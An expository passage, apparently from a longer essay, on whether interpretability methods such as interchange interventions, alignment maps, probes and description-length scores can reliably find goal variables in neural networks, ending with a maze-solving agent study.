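Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone looked for goals in neural networks. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam suggested that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the steps match. In 1988, he argued that this condition is far too weak, because even a rock meets it for every computation with finitely many states. Since a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, anyone can pair ten successive states of the rock, in order, with the ten states that a program passes through. John Searle made a similar point by saying that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the right structure.

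According to Geiger and colleagues, arguments like these convinced many philosophers that implementation needs stricter criteria. David Chalmers replied that the pairing covers only what the rock did, not what it would have done from a different starting state. He required a system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, with matching causal relations between them. The interchange test imposes a similar requirement, since it involves changing one part and checking the consequences.

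Chalmers's condition still depends on which ways of dividing a system into parts are acceptable. In a neural network, the alignment map defines that division, and a flexible enough map brings back Putnam's problem.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that passing the interchange test is uninformative if the map can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The result covers swaps of values that real inputs can produce, which are the swaps researchers normally test.

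1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
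5. The network gives the correct answer for every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption when their weights are random. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, without rounding. Other networks can violate the assumption, for example by setting all negative activations to zero. The third assumption can fail in language models whose vocabulary is very large relative to the size of their layers, but this seems rare in practice.

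The proof constructs the map in three steps.

1. **Ordinary runs.** The map translates each state of a layer so that every single coordinate identifies the whole state. There are always enough numbers for this, because the states form a list and the real numbers don't.
2. **Mixtures.** After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source run and the others identify the base run. Together they contain everything needed to work out the algorithm's prediction. If the mixture matches no ordinary run, the map is still free to translate it back into any activations.
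3. **Outputs.** The map translates each mixture into activations that make the later layers produce the predicted output. Such activations exist by the third assumption. Since tiny changes to them leave the output the same, there are enough for every mixture to get its own, and the map stays invertible.

The later layers then only carry out a choice that the map has already made.

On the grid, this construction would allow a hypothesis that had failed the interchange test to pass it. For example, the network that reads stored tables failed the test for a separate column variable. With (7, 7) as the base target and (5, 2) as the source target, the swap should have made the agent step north from (2, 3), but copying table entries could only produce "east" or "south".

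An unrestricted map can produce "north". Every target has a different table, so the map can use the table for (7, 7) to compute that the target was further north. It can then translate the mixture into activations very close to those for target (2, 7), whose table has "north" at (2, 3). The hypothesis then passes, even though no part of the network compares the target with the agent's position.

Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting, because building the map requires perfect knowledge of the network and of every state it can reach. The grid has 4,096 inputs, so there are 16,773,120 pairs in which base and source differ, and the map has to produce the right move for each pair. Storing these moves at 2 bits each takes about 33.5 million bits, which is 4,095 times as much as all 64 policy tables. A shorter map would have to calculate the moves by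 some rule, so it would contain a planner of its own.

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

### Random networks that pass the test

To find out what is learnable, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The simplest left the neurons unchanged, the second was a linear map equivalent to a rotation, and the third was a reversible neural network, which is non-linear and becomes more powerful with more layers.

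They first returned to the equality task with its two pairs of shapes, which their small three-layer network solved almost perfectly. With linear maps, the model with two intermediate equalities fitted well in the early layers but much worse in the third, which suggests that the early layers hold the comparisons. With the non-linear map, the same model fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the fit no longer indicated which layers hold the comparisons.

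The most powerful non-linear map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% even on a network with random weights that had never learned the task. A researcher who saw only this score could easily conclude that the network compares shapes. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

All three kinds of map failed for the high-level model that stores only the identity of the first shape, as rotations had before. Accuracy stayed near 50%. According to the theorem, a suitable map should exist, and further tests suggested that the network does retain the first shape. Sutter and colleagues therefore suspect that their reversible network was too small. The map would have to compare a shape from one run with a shape from another, which is probably harder than combining two yes-or-no values. Limiting the map's size can evidently keep some false explanations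 from fitting the network, but the others still fit under the same limit.

The second task, indirect object identification, uses language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which have published checkpoints from throughout training.

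Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the two smaller models after training, even though they had not learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of these small models become confined to a narrow range of directions late in training, which makes it harder for the map to extract the necessary information.

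A random transformer can pass the test because its activations differ between sentences and because, for each name, some change to those activations will make the network output it. The map can supply the change that produces the required name. When base and source are the same run, the map has no effect and the network gives its ordinary wrong answer. A normal test uses different runs, so the map can determine the output.

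For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to master the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's and came close to perfect only at the end. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they can't justify formally. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may have learned part of it themselves.

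Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly. For example, there is evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix. If the researcher allows any map, she can find any variable she looks for. No accepted principle determines how complex a map she should allow. A similar dispute over probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from activations, was also never settled.

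### A goal made from two unrelated directions

Linear maps rule out the theorem's construction, but they can still create a variable that the network doesn't use. Suppose the walking agent is now in a corridor, with its target at either the east or west end. One layer of its network holds three numbers.

- $d$ marks the context. It is 1 if the target is in the east and −1 if it is in the west, but no later layer uses it.
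- $t$ is the entry that the agent has read from a stored policy table. It is 1 for "east" and −1 for "west".
- $s$ also affects the move, but it is 0 in every ordinary run.

The agent steps east if $t + s$ is positive, steps west if it is negative, and stays where it is if it is 0. In ordinary runs, the table alone therefore determines its moves.

The researcher's map translates $(d, t, s)$ into $(d, t, s - d)$. This map is linear, and it is invertible because adding the first coordinate to the third gives back $s$. She replaces the first coordinate, which she calls the goal, with its value from the source run and translates the result back into activations. The new value of $s$ is the source run's $d$ minus the base run's $d$.

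| Target in base run | Target in source run | $t$ | New $s$ | $t + s$ | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | East | 1 | 0 | 1 | East |
| East | West | 1 | −2 | −1 | West |
| West | East | −1 | 2 | 1 | East |
| West | West | −1 | 0 | −1 | West |

After every swap, the agent walks towards the source run's target, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. The high-level model consists only of a one-bit goal and the rule "step towards it". But the agent would walk the same way if she deleted $d$. Her map connects a number that the agent doesn't use to one that is normally inactive.

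*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) studies variables of this kind. A discriminative direction, such as $d$, separates two classes of input in activation space. A steering direction, such as $s$, is one where a large enough push changes the output predictably. A parasite feature is an apparent variable that an alignment map creates by linking a discriminative direction to a causally unrelated steering direction.

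They prove that an invertible linear map can do this under three conditions. The first two are that the layer has a discriminative direction and a steering direction. The third is that the two directions aren't parallel and that

$$2\,\delta\,\gamma > \sigma\,(\mu + \theta).$$

$\delta$ is how far each class lies from the dividing line along the discriminative direction, and $\sigma$ is how much members of one class differ along that direction. For steering, $\theta$ is the threshold at which the output changes, $\mu$ is the largest distance between any ordinary run and zero, and $\gamma$ is the smallest distance between any ordinary run and a threshold. When the condition holds, a swap between classes can push the activations across the threshold, while a swap within a class leaves them on the same side.

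The map works by reading in one direction and writing in another. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations in the base and source runs, the swap gives

$$h_b + \langle r, h_s - h_b \rangle\, w.$$

The inner product measures how far apart the two runs are along the reading direction $r$, and the map adds that amount of the writing direction $w$. For a parasite feature, $r$ is the discriminative direction and $w$ contains a large share of the steering direction. In the corridor, $r$ reads $d$, and adding $w$ changes $d$ and $s$ by equal amounts.

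Rotations are safer because they have to read and write in the same direction, so they can't amplify the signal. In the corridor, a rotation by 45 degrees between $d$ and $s$ changes $s$ by only 1 when the targets differ, so the sum $t + s$ is 0 and the agent stays put. But if the network marked its targets with 2 and −2, the same rotation would change $s$ by 2 and the false goal would pass. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations, which requires the two classes to be further apart relative to the steering threshold.

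### Parasite features in language models

The first experiment used a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. Under this rule, "the man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "the woman next to the counter" with "are". Language models track a noun's gender to choose between "he" and "she" and its number to choose between "is" and "are", but predicting English text doesn't require connecting the two.

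Sutter and colleagues looked for a gender variable that controls the verb in a Pythia model with one billion parameters. Rotations had some effect, but a slightly more flexible map, which added a linear map on just two coordinates after the rotation, had a much stronger one. With this map, swapping the supposed variable between sentences about men and women shifted the model towards singular or plural verbs, even on sentences the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

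The extra flexibility helped less consistently in two other models. It improved the best result in Qwen2-1.5B, where the swap made the intended verb form about 17 times more likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, a plain rotation did at least as well, at about 13 times. Sutter and colleagues do not settle why, but one possibility is that rotations find parasite features there too.

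The second experiment is more troubling because, unlike the gender rule, it tests a variable that researchers had considered plausible. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, because the ones digits add up to more than 9. Adding 18 and 11 does not. If a model stores a carry variable, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99% of such sums correctly, but searches using rotations had failed to find the variable in it.

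The slightly more flexible map appeared to find it, and Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think that it had found a parasite.

The researchers moved the activations to many points on the plane formed by the map's two special coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were clearly separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the perpendicular diagonal, and the ordinary sums lay in a region where it did not change. The pattern was different for a real variable. When the researchers aligned the subject's grammatical number with the verb's, singular and plural sentences each lay in the region where the model produces the matching verb form.

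They then deleted both coordinates from the layer, and accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. If the model used these coordinates to carry, deleting them should have made many of its answers wrong. Deleting two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a margin of 0.13 points, so the supposed carry variable may contribute slightly. The small drop doesn't prove that the model ignores these coordinates, because other parts of a language model can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

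The most convincing check tested whether the same kind of map could also produce absurd effects. It could make the carry signal change the answer by any amount from 1 to 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy each time. No sensible method of addition adds 3 to the answer because of a carry. If the map can produce that effect as easily as the correct one, its success with 10 is weak evidence of how the model adds. This test hasn't found a carry variable, though the model may still have one, perhaps in a non-linear form.

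A researcher looking for goals could use this last check too. After finding a variable that makes the corridor agent walk to a different target, she could fit another map that makes the same context signal do something pointless, such as sending the agent away from its target. This is easy in the corridor, where replacing $s - d$ with $s + d$ and doubling the coefficient of $d$ makes swaps push the agent in the opposite direction. If the pointless effect scored equally well, the first score would be weak evidence that the variable encodes a goal.

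### The dispute over subspace illusions

The corridor agent also illustrates an earlier dispute. Makelov and colleagues had described interpretability illusions, in which a swap links two directions in the network. The first separates inputs but can't affect the output, and the second, which is dormant, affects the output but doesn't vary between inputs. They considered a variable that works this way unfaithful to the network because it relies on the first direction, which later layers ignore.

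Wu and colleagues answered that using an ignored direction isn't wrong in itself, because the direction in which a network stores a real variable can easily have a component that later layers ignore. In the corridor, for example, if a researcher swapped $d$ and $t$ together, the agent would follow the source run's target, and copying $d$ would do no harm. They also argued that some of the supposed illusions may result from how researchers evaluate the swaps, and that whether a swap counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causation.

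Their reply is right about swaps like that one, where the change affects the move through $t$, just as in ordinary runs. It doesn't justify the false goal, which affects the move through $s$. Sutter and colleagues therefore base their objection on whether the two directions are causally unrelated, and treat the illusions described by Makelov and colleagues as a special case. A discriminative direction can have a real use elsewhere in the network, as gender does in choosing a pronoun, and still be a parasite when a map links it to verbs.

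However, they have no general definition of "causally unrelated". They suggest that two directions should usually qualify if they concern unrelated features of the data, or if moving along one doesn't shift the decision boundary on the other. Gender and verb number clearly meet the first condition. A carry and a change of 10 in the answer are closely related in arithmetic, so the case there rests on the model's geometry, the deletion and the absurd effects. Goals will usually be like the carry, because the task relates the signal that marks a target to the direction that steers movement. A researcher therefore can't dismiss a link between them just because it sounds implausible.

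### Testing the map on new cases

Another reply is to judge the map itself by how well it predicts. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to explore which mappings are acceptable. Putnam's pairing fails this test because the rock's ten recorded states don't indicate what the eleventh will be. The map in the proof of the 2025 theorem has the same weakness, because it only repeats answers that someone has put into it.

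This reply has some experimental support. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map for indirect object identification on sentences with names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. This suggests that the map had learned facts about particular names instead of finding a general variable in the model. But in their main experiments, the learned maps did work on new examples that resembled the training examples, so testing a map on similar examples is a weak test.

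Parasite features can work even on new vocabulary. Sutter and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and had it judge their sentiment. They linked the topic of the sentence, entertainment or food, to a positive or negative judgement. They then tested the map on new nouns and adjectives. Swapping the topic still made the intended judgement 37 times more likely relative to the other one. The map generalises because the model itself separates food from entertainment and has a general direction for sentiment.

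So a researcher has to vary more than the examples. Suppose she extends the corridor by a few squares that the stored table doesn't cover, so that $t$ is 0 there. If she swaps the false goal between runs with different targets, $s$ becomes 2 or −2 and the agent still walks as her model predicts. But in an ordinary run it stands still. If she tested only swapped runs, she would miss this failure, because the map itself supplies the value that makes the agent walk. She would find it by comparing her model's predictions with what the agent does in new situations without intervening.

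Generalisation tests can also involve changing other parts of the network. Deleting her goal variable does not stop the corridor agent from finding the target, but changing the table does make a difference. If the agent really used the variable, these results would be reversed.

### Including the map in the length

An explanation of a network consists of a high-level model and an alignment map, so its length has to include both, along with corrections for any wrong predictions:

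$$L(\text{model}) + L(\text{map}) + L(\text{corrections}).$$

If a researcher leaves out the second term, she can shorten her model by moving its contents into the map. On the grid, the map that rescued the refuted hypothesis has to contain either millions of separate choices or a rule that calculates them. If she counts those bits, the hypothesis no longer looks simple. The same applies to the random Pythia models, where the map has to perform nearly all of the task.

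The count also gives a reason to prefer linear maps without banning others. A non-linear map can still be the better choice if it is simple and makes the rest of the explanation much shorter or more accurate. This doesn't completely resolve the dilemma, since the result depends on how many bits she assigns to each map.

However, counting the map's bits will often fail to rule out parasite features. The map that produced the false carry variable adds only a two-by-two matrix to a rotation, and the corridor map differs by a single coefficient from one that leaves all three numbers unchanged. The extra length is tiny compared with the improvement in accuracy. A researcher therefore also has to check that the network uses the variable in ordinary runs.

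## Measuring description length on a real network

To use description length in practice, a researcher has to put a price on every part of an explanation. If she splits the high-level model into its mechanisms and the values of its goal variable, and adds the map and the errors, she gets a sum of four lengths:

$$L(\text{map}) + L(\text{mechanisms}) + L(\text{values}) + L(\text{errors}).$$

The values are the contents of the goal variable in each context. The errors are the swaps for which the high-level model mispredicts the network's behavior, each listed with its correction. The sum is a score, not a message anyone would send, because a receiver who had the network could run it instead.

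No published method seems to score causal abstractions this way. Sutter and colleagues come close by comparing maps of increasing complexity, but they judge each map only by its interchange intervention accuracy.

The eight-by-eight grid shows how bits move between the four parts. Suppose a simple map takes 200 bits, the planner takes 1,000 (as in the break-even count), and the instructions for reading a table take 50.

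| Explanation | Map | Mechanisms | Values | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and planner | 200 | 1,000 | 384 | 0 | 1,584 |
| Policy table as the goal | 200 | 50 | 8,192 | 0 | 8,442 |
| Target and a stored list of all moves | 200 | 8,242 | 384 | 0 | 8,826 |
| Target and a crude planner | 200 | 700 | 384 | 4,032 | 5,316 |
| Target and planner, for a network with random weights | 200 | 1,000 | 384 | 8,192 | 9,776 |
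| The same, with a map that contains a planner | 1,200 | 1,000 | 384 | 0 | 2,584 |

A relabelled policy takes almost no bits to describe its mechanism but very many to describe its values. If the later layers store the moves instead, those bits count toward the mechanism. The crude planner never steps south, so it is wrong for 288 of the 4,096 combinations of target and position, and each correction takes 14 bits.

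The last two rows concern a network that doesn't plan at all. With a simple map, its moves after a swap are unrelated to the target, so the researcher must list them all as errors. A flexible map can remove the errors by working out the moves itself, which adds only 1,000 bits. The total falls to 2,584 bits, far below either table, although the explanation is still false. If the code also let the map and the mechanism share one copy of the planner, the total would be almost as low as for the true explanation in the first row. She therefore has to count the bits for each part separately and test how well the same kind of map does when there is nothing to find.

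### Paying for unseen cases

Nobody knows the shortest way to write down a rotation of a thousand neurons, or a planner spread over several layers. Prequential coding avoids this problem by measuring how much data a learner needs before it predicts well. The measure is defined using an imaginary sender who transmits the agent's moves to a receiver.

1. Both sides know every target and position. They agree on a learner, meaning a network architecture, its initial weights and a training procedure.
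2. The sender transmits the first block of moves without any help, at 2 bits per move.
3. Both sides train the learner on that block. They get identical models, so the sender never has to transmit any weights.
4. The sender uses the model's predictions to encode the next block. If the model gave a move the probability $p$, that move costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
5. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until no moves are left.

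If there are $K$ possible moves and the blocks end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total is

$$t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}),$$

where $p_i$ is the model after block $i$, $x$ stands for the inputs and $y$ for the moves.

We compare two learners on the grid's 4,096 combinations, sent in random order. One only memorises, and the other can find the column-then-row rule. We assume the second learner has found the rule after 256 moves and from then on gives the right move a probability of 0.99.

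| Moves sent | Cost for the memoriser (bits) | Cost for the learner that finds the rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Next 64 | 128 | 64 |
| Next 128 | 256 | 64 |
| Remaining 3,840 | 7,680 | 56 |
| Total | 8,192 | 312 |

The memoriser needs 2 bits for every new combination of target and position, however many it has already stored, while the other learner needs almost none once it has learned the rule.

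The total also gives an estimate of the model's own length. Both sides end with a model trained on all the data. If they had started with it, they could have encoded the moves in fewer bits. Yang and colleagues call the difference regret. On a graph of bits per example, regret is the area between the learning curve and its final level, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses it as the description length of the final model. By this measure, the memoriser's model takes all 8,192 bits, because its finished table makes no errors. The other model takes about 253 bits.

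Each block should contain combinations that did not appear in earlier blocks, and preferably some new targets. Every swap of the target results in one of the same 4,096 combinations. If the researcher divides the pairs of base and source runs into blocks at random, a memoriser will soon have stored every combination and can predict millions of further swaps without adding to the description length.

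She also has to encode the variable's contents. If she counts only the bits for the step from variable to move, a policy table gets the shortest description, because reading an entry is easier to learn than planning. She could train a second learner to predict the contents from the context. Encoding a new target then takes at most 6 bits if the variable holds coordinates, and up to 128 if it holds a table. But a good enough learner will eventually discover how the table depends on the target, and after that, encoding a policy table takes only slightly more bits than encoding a goal.

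### Probes and their controls

Interpretability researchers had the same problem years earlier with probing classifiers, or probes. With enough data, a powerful probe can learn any task from activations that preserve the input, just as an unrestricted alignment map can fit any algorithm.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For a control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used the same tag in every sentence. ELMo wasn't trained on these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them.

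A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the first probe and 26.0 for the linear one. The hidden layer added almost nothing except the capacity to memorize random tags. Shrinking it from 1,000 units to 10 raised the probe's selectivity to 16.6 points with hardly any loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the usual way of restraining probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

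This method still requires searching for a probe of the right size. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with code length. It used prequential coding, with blocks that started at 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled in size. In ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings, the real tags took 96 kilobits to encode and the random ones took 515, although the accuracies were fairly close at 97.5% and 91.9%.

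In the embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was almost twice as long. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on that layer. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of them, and code length ranked them correctly in all ten.

They also used a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and uses fewer bits for weights that don't need to be precise. Training with this code removes unnecessary neurons. For probes of the network's first layer, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each shrank to 55 and 35 with the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 with the random ones. A researcher could compare alignment maps in the same way, by checking how much of each map remains when every weight adds to the description length.

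Adding the lengths together requires a fixed exchange rate between errors and complexity. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, measure the two separately. They look for probes that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity, and compare the curves that these probes form for different representations. They can also reduce a curve to a single number, the volume it encloses, but only after setting an upper limit on complexity. For alignment maps, such a curve would show whether a trained network reaches a given interchange accuracy with a much simpler map than a random network does.

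Control tasks also have a weakness, because interpreting them requires assuming that the probe alone is responsible for learning the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that obtains the tags by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48% on a control task with random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, while tests with random models had suggested the opposite. One explanation is that the language model's representations made the random tags easier to learn.

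A control also has to account for the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will work. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict well from position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Against the shuffled labels, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes in the main results. It averaged 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where the gap between chance and perfect prediction is 0.5.

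Probes only read activations, but control tasks can also be used with methods that intervene on a network. *CausalGym* (Arora et al., 2024), a benchmark of linguistic behaviours, adapts them so that a method gets less credit for effects it could produce anyway. Distributed alignment search performed very well on the benchmark, but it is also the kind of method that most needs a control, because it learns its map from the effects it is supposed to find.

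On the grid, a researcher could fill in 64 tables at random, assign one to each target, and fit a map that makes the network follow them after a swap. Nothing in training would have put these tables in the network. If the map needs 5,000 bits for the random tables and 300 for the real planner, most of the planner's structure is probably in the network. If it needs about the same number for both, the map may have supplied the planner. Random tables won't expose a parasite feature, because it needs only a simple map. She should therefore also run the earlier check with a short, pointless rule.

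### Pricing the weights themselves

Prequential coding can't show whether the mechanism after the goal variable is a planner or a stored list of moves, because a learner trained on the mechanism's inputs and outputs may find a rule that the network doesn't use. Telling the two apart requires measuring the network's own weights. Linear parameter decomposition comes closest to doing this. It splits the weights into components that add up to the originals, and is designed to explain each output with few, simple components.

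In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) derived the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, from the minimum description length principle. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, keeps only those, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. It also penalises a component for the ranks of its matrices. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in which it acts.

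They tested the method on three kinds of toy network whose mechanisms they already knew. In one, 50 neurons had to compute 100 simple functions, so every neuron took part in several. The method recovered roughly one component per function, even when the neurons were split between two layers. Some components mixed two functions, more often in the two-layer version. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, and the method often needed extensive tuning to find the right answer.

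*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation required by using rank-one matrices, and replaced the gradient estimates with a test. If the network doesn't need a component for some input, removing any random fraction of that component should leave the output unchanged. The method worked on the earlier toy networks and on two harder ones, but the rank-one pieces still had to be grouped into complete mechanisms.

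Random removal was too weak a test for language models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces to remove. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were needed at each position in a text.

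They justify such a strict test with a false decomposition that works like a lookup table. For every training input, someone invents a component that produces the right output and marks it as necessary for that input only. One leftover component makes all the components sum to the real weights. This decomposition reproduces the training outputs perfectly but doesn't show how the network computes them. The test rejects it because partly restoring the components invented for other inputs disturbs the output. A lookup table that the network really contains should pass the test, and a researcher might recognise it by its many rarely used components.

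The decomposition was less faithful than they wanted. When they kept only the pieces with an estimated importance above one half, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 3.02, about the original model's loss after 8% of its training. They also measured how far the adversary could move the model's predictions, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence reached 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. They argue that some weakness is acceptable because inactive circuits add a little noise and an unlimited adversary can make all of that noise push the same way, but they don't know how much robustness to require.

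Their formula for grouping pieces into components also shows how a description length can leave out the bits that matter. It minimises

$$\sum_i s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i),$$

where $k$ is the number of components, $s_i$ is how often the network needs component $i$, $r_i$ is its rank and $\alpha$ is the price of complexity. The formula omits the cost of sending the components themselves, since this happens once and becomes negligible over a large dataset.

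That is reasonable for grouping the pieces of one network, but it would mislead a researcher comparing a table with a planner. Suppose a table has 4,096 components of rank one, one for each move, and every input needs just one of them. The description length per input is $12 + \alpha$ bits. If a planner has ten such components and each input needs six, its description length is about $20 + 6\alpha$ bits. The table has the shorter description whatever the value of $\alpha$, because the formula doesn't count the bits needed to describe its other 4,095 entries.

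Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled measure of how simple a computation is, and that rank and frequency of use are only stand-ins. None of the three papers on parameter decomposition tests an agent whose goal can be changed, so it remains unknown whether these methods can distinguish a planner from a stored policy.

### What changes the count

The choice of code can greatly affect the measured description length. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) used prequential coding to compress the labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 4.10 kilobits, about 2% of their original length. Variational codes compressed much less in their image experiments, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes them as often loose. For ELMo, however, the two codes gave similar results,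 and Voita and Titov suggest that the particular variational method may explain the difference from the image experiments. A researcher would be wise to try both codes and trust the ranking of description lengths more than any single value.

Prequential code length also depends on the learner. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats it as the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm. An inefficient training procedure increases the measured length of a simple rule, so *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) notes that the total is only an upper bound on the joint complexity of the data and the model. A well-chosen architecture reduces the measured length. The planning network in the maze experiments already contained most of a planning algorithm, so it could learn a planner from relatively few examples.

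A planner could therefore also be hidden in the learner. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes that a complete code has to include the learner's own description length. Researchers usually leave it out, which does no harm when they use the same learner for every explanation they compare and didn't design it to favour one of them. Voita and Titov's results were stable across five random seeds and ten probe settings, but all ten settings used ordinary networks with one or two hidden layers.

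Description length also depends on how precisely the network is stored. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate the precision each piece of a network needs to keep the total error below a chosen limit. Pieces used often need more bits because their rounding errors add to the total more often. If the total error grows with the square of the rounding error, cutting the limit to a quarter adds one bit to every number stored. For the 28 million weights of their model outside its word embeddings, that would add 28 million bits, thousands of times more than the difference between a planner and a table on the grid. Subtracting two totals of that size is unlikely to reveal a planner, so the researcher needs to isolate the mechanism of interest and measure only that.

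She also has to decide how many errors to allow. The crude planner on the grid gets 93% of all target swaps right. If she accepts any explanation that scores above 90% and picks the shortest without penalizing errors, she will choose the crude planner, at 1,284 bits, over the correct one, at 1,584. Her model will then predict that an agent standing directly north of its target walks away from it.

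## What trained agents show

Researchers have edited goal-like variables in agents that solve mazes, gather resources and push boxes. They measured how the edits changed the agents' behaviour, but not the description length of the variables or of the mechanisms that read them, so any bit count for these agents is a rough estimate from published figures. The experiments do provide other evidence about whether an agent has a compact goal, a compiled policy or a set of stored responses.

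### A mouse that looks for cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that steers a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. In new mazes the cheese could be anywhere, and the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

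About halfway through the network, one layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids and found eleven channels whose positive activations track the cheese's position. They then copied these channels from one maze into another, much as in an interchange intervention, and checked the mouse's most probable move at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Over 200 mazes, that move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

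The 40% counts changed moves rather than moves that match a prediction, so it isn't an interchange intervention accuracy. Moving the cheese often leaves the correct move unchanged, so even a perfect goal variable would score below 100%. The 11% suggests that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position.

Mini and colleagues also tried to send the mouse to squares of their choice. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often made it walk to the matching part of the maze. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These scores reflect the probability of each move, not of reaching the square. If every move had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would have less than a 3% chance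 of completing a ten-step path without deviating, though it might still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

The score fell as the chosen square got further from the path between the mouse's starting point and the top-right corner. The unedited mouse also rarely visits squares far from that path, so Mini and colleagues compared the scores with and without the edit. The edit raised the score at every distance.

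In an informal version of the partial-edit test, changing one activation in a cheese channel redirected whole journeys, which suggests that the channel encodes a location rather than a policy table. The mouse also reached the cheese 71.4% of the time in mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, although the cheese was outside the region used in training. A policy table learned in training wouldn't cover these positions. However, the network's design may explain part of this success, because it is convolutional and applies the same small filters all over the image.

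A compact location is therefore the best explanation of the eleven channels, but it is less certain that this location is a goal. Mini and colleagues recorded how the layer's activations change when cheese is added to a maze, then subtracted that change while the mouse walked. The mouse usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. This is good evidence that these activations, unlike a parasite feature, are used by the network in ordinary runs, although the subtraction affected all 128 channels, not only the eleven. The result also suggests that the channels encode where the cheese is, while later layers determine whether the mouse goes there. Adding the same change didn't make the mouse seek cheese more often, which it might have done if the change controlled how much the mouse wanted cheese.

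### Several targets and one flat shift

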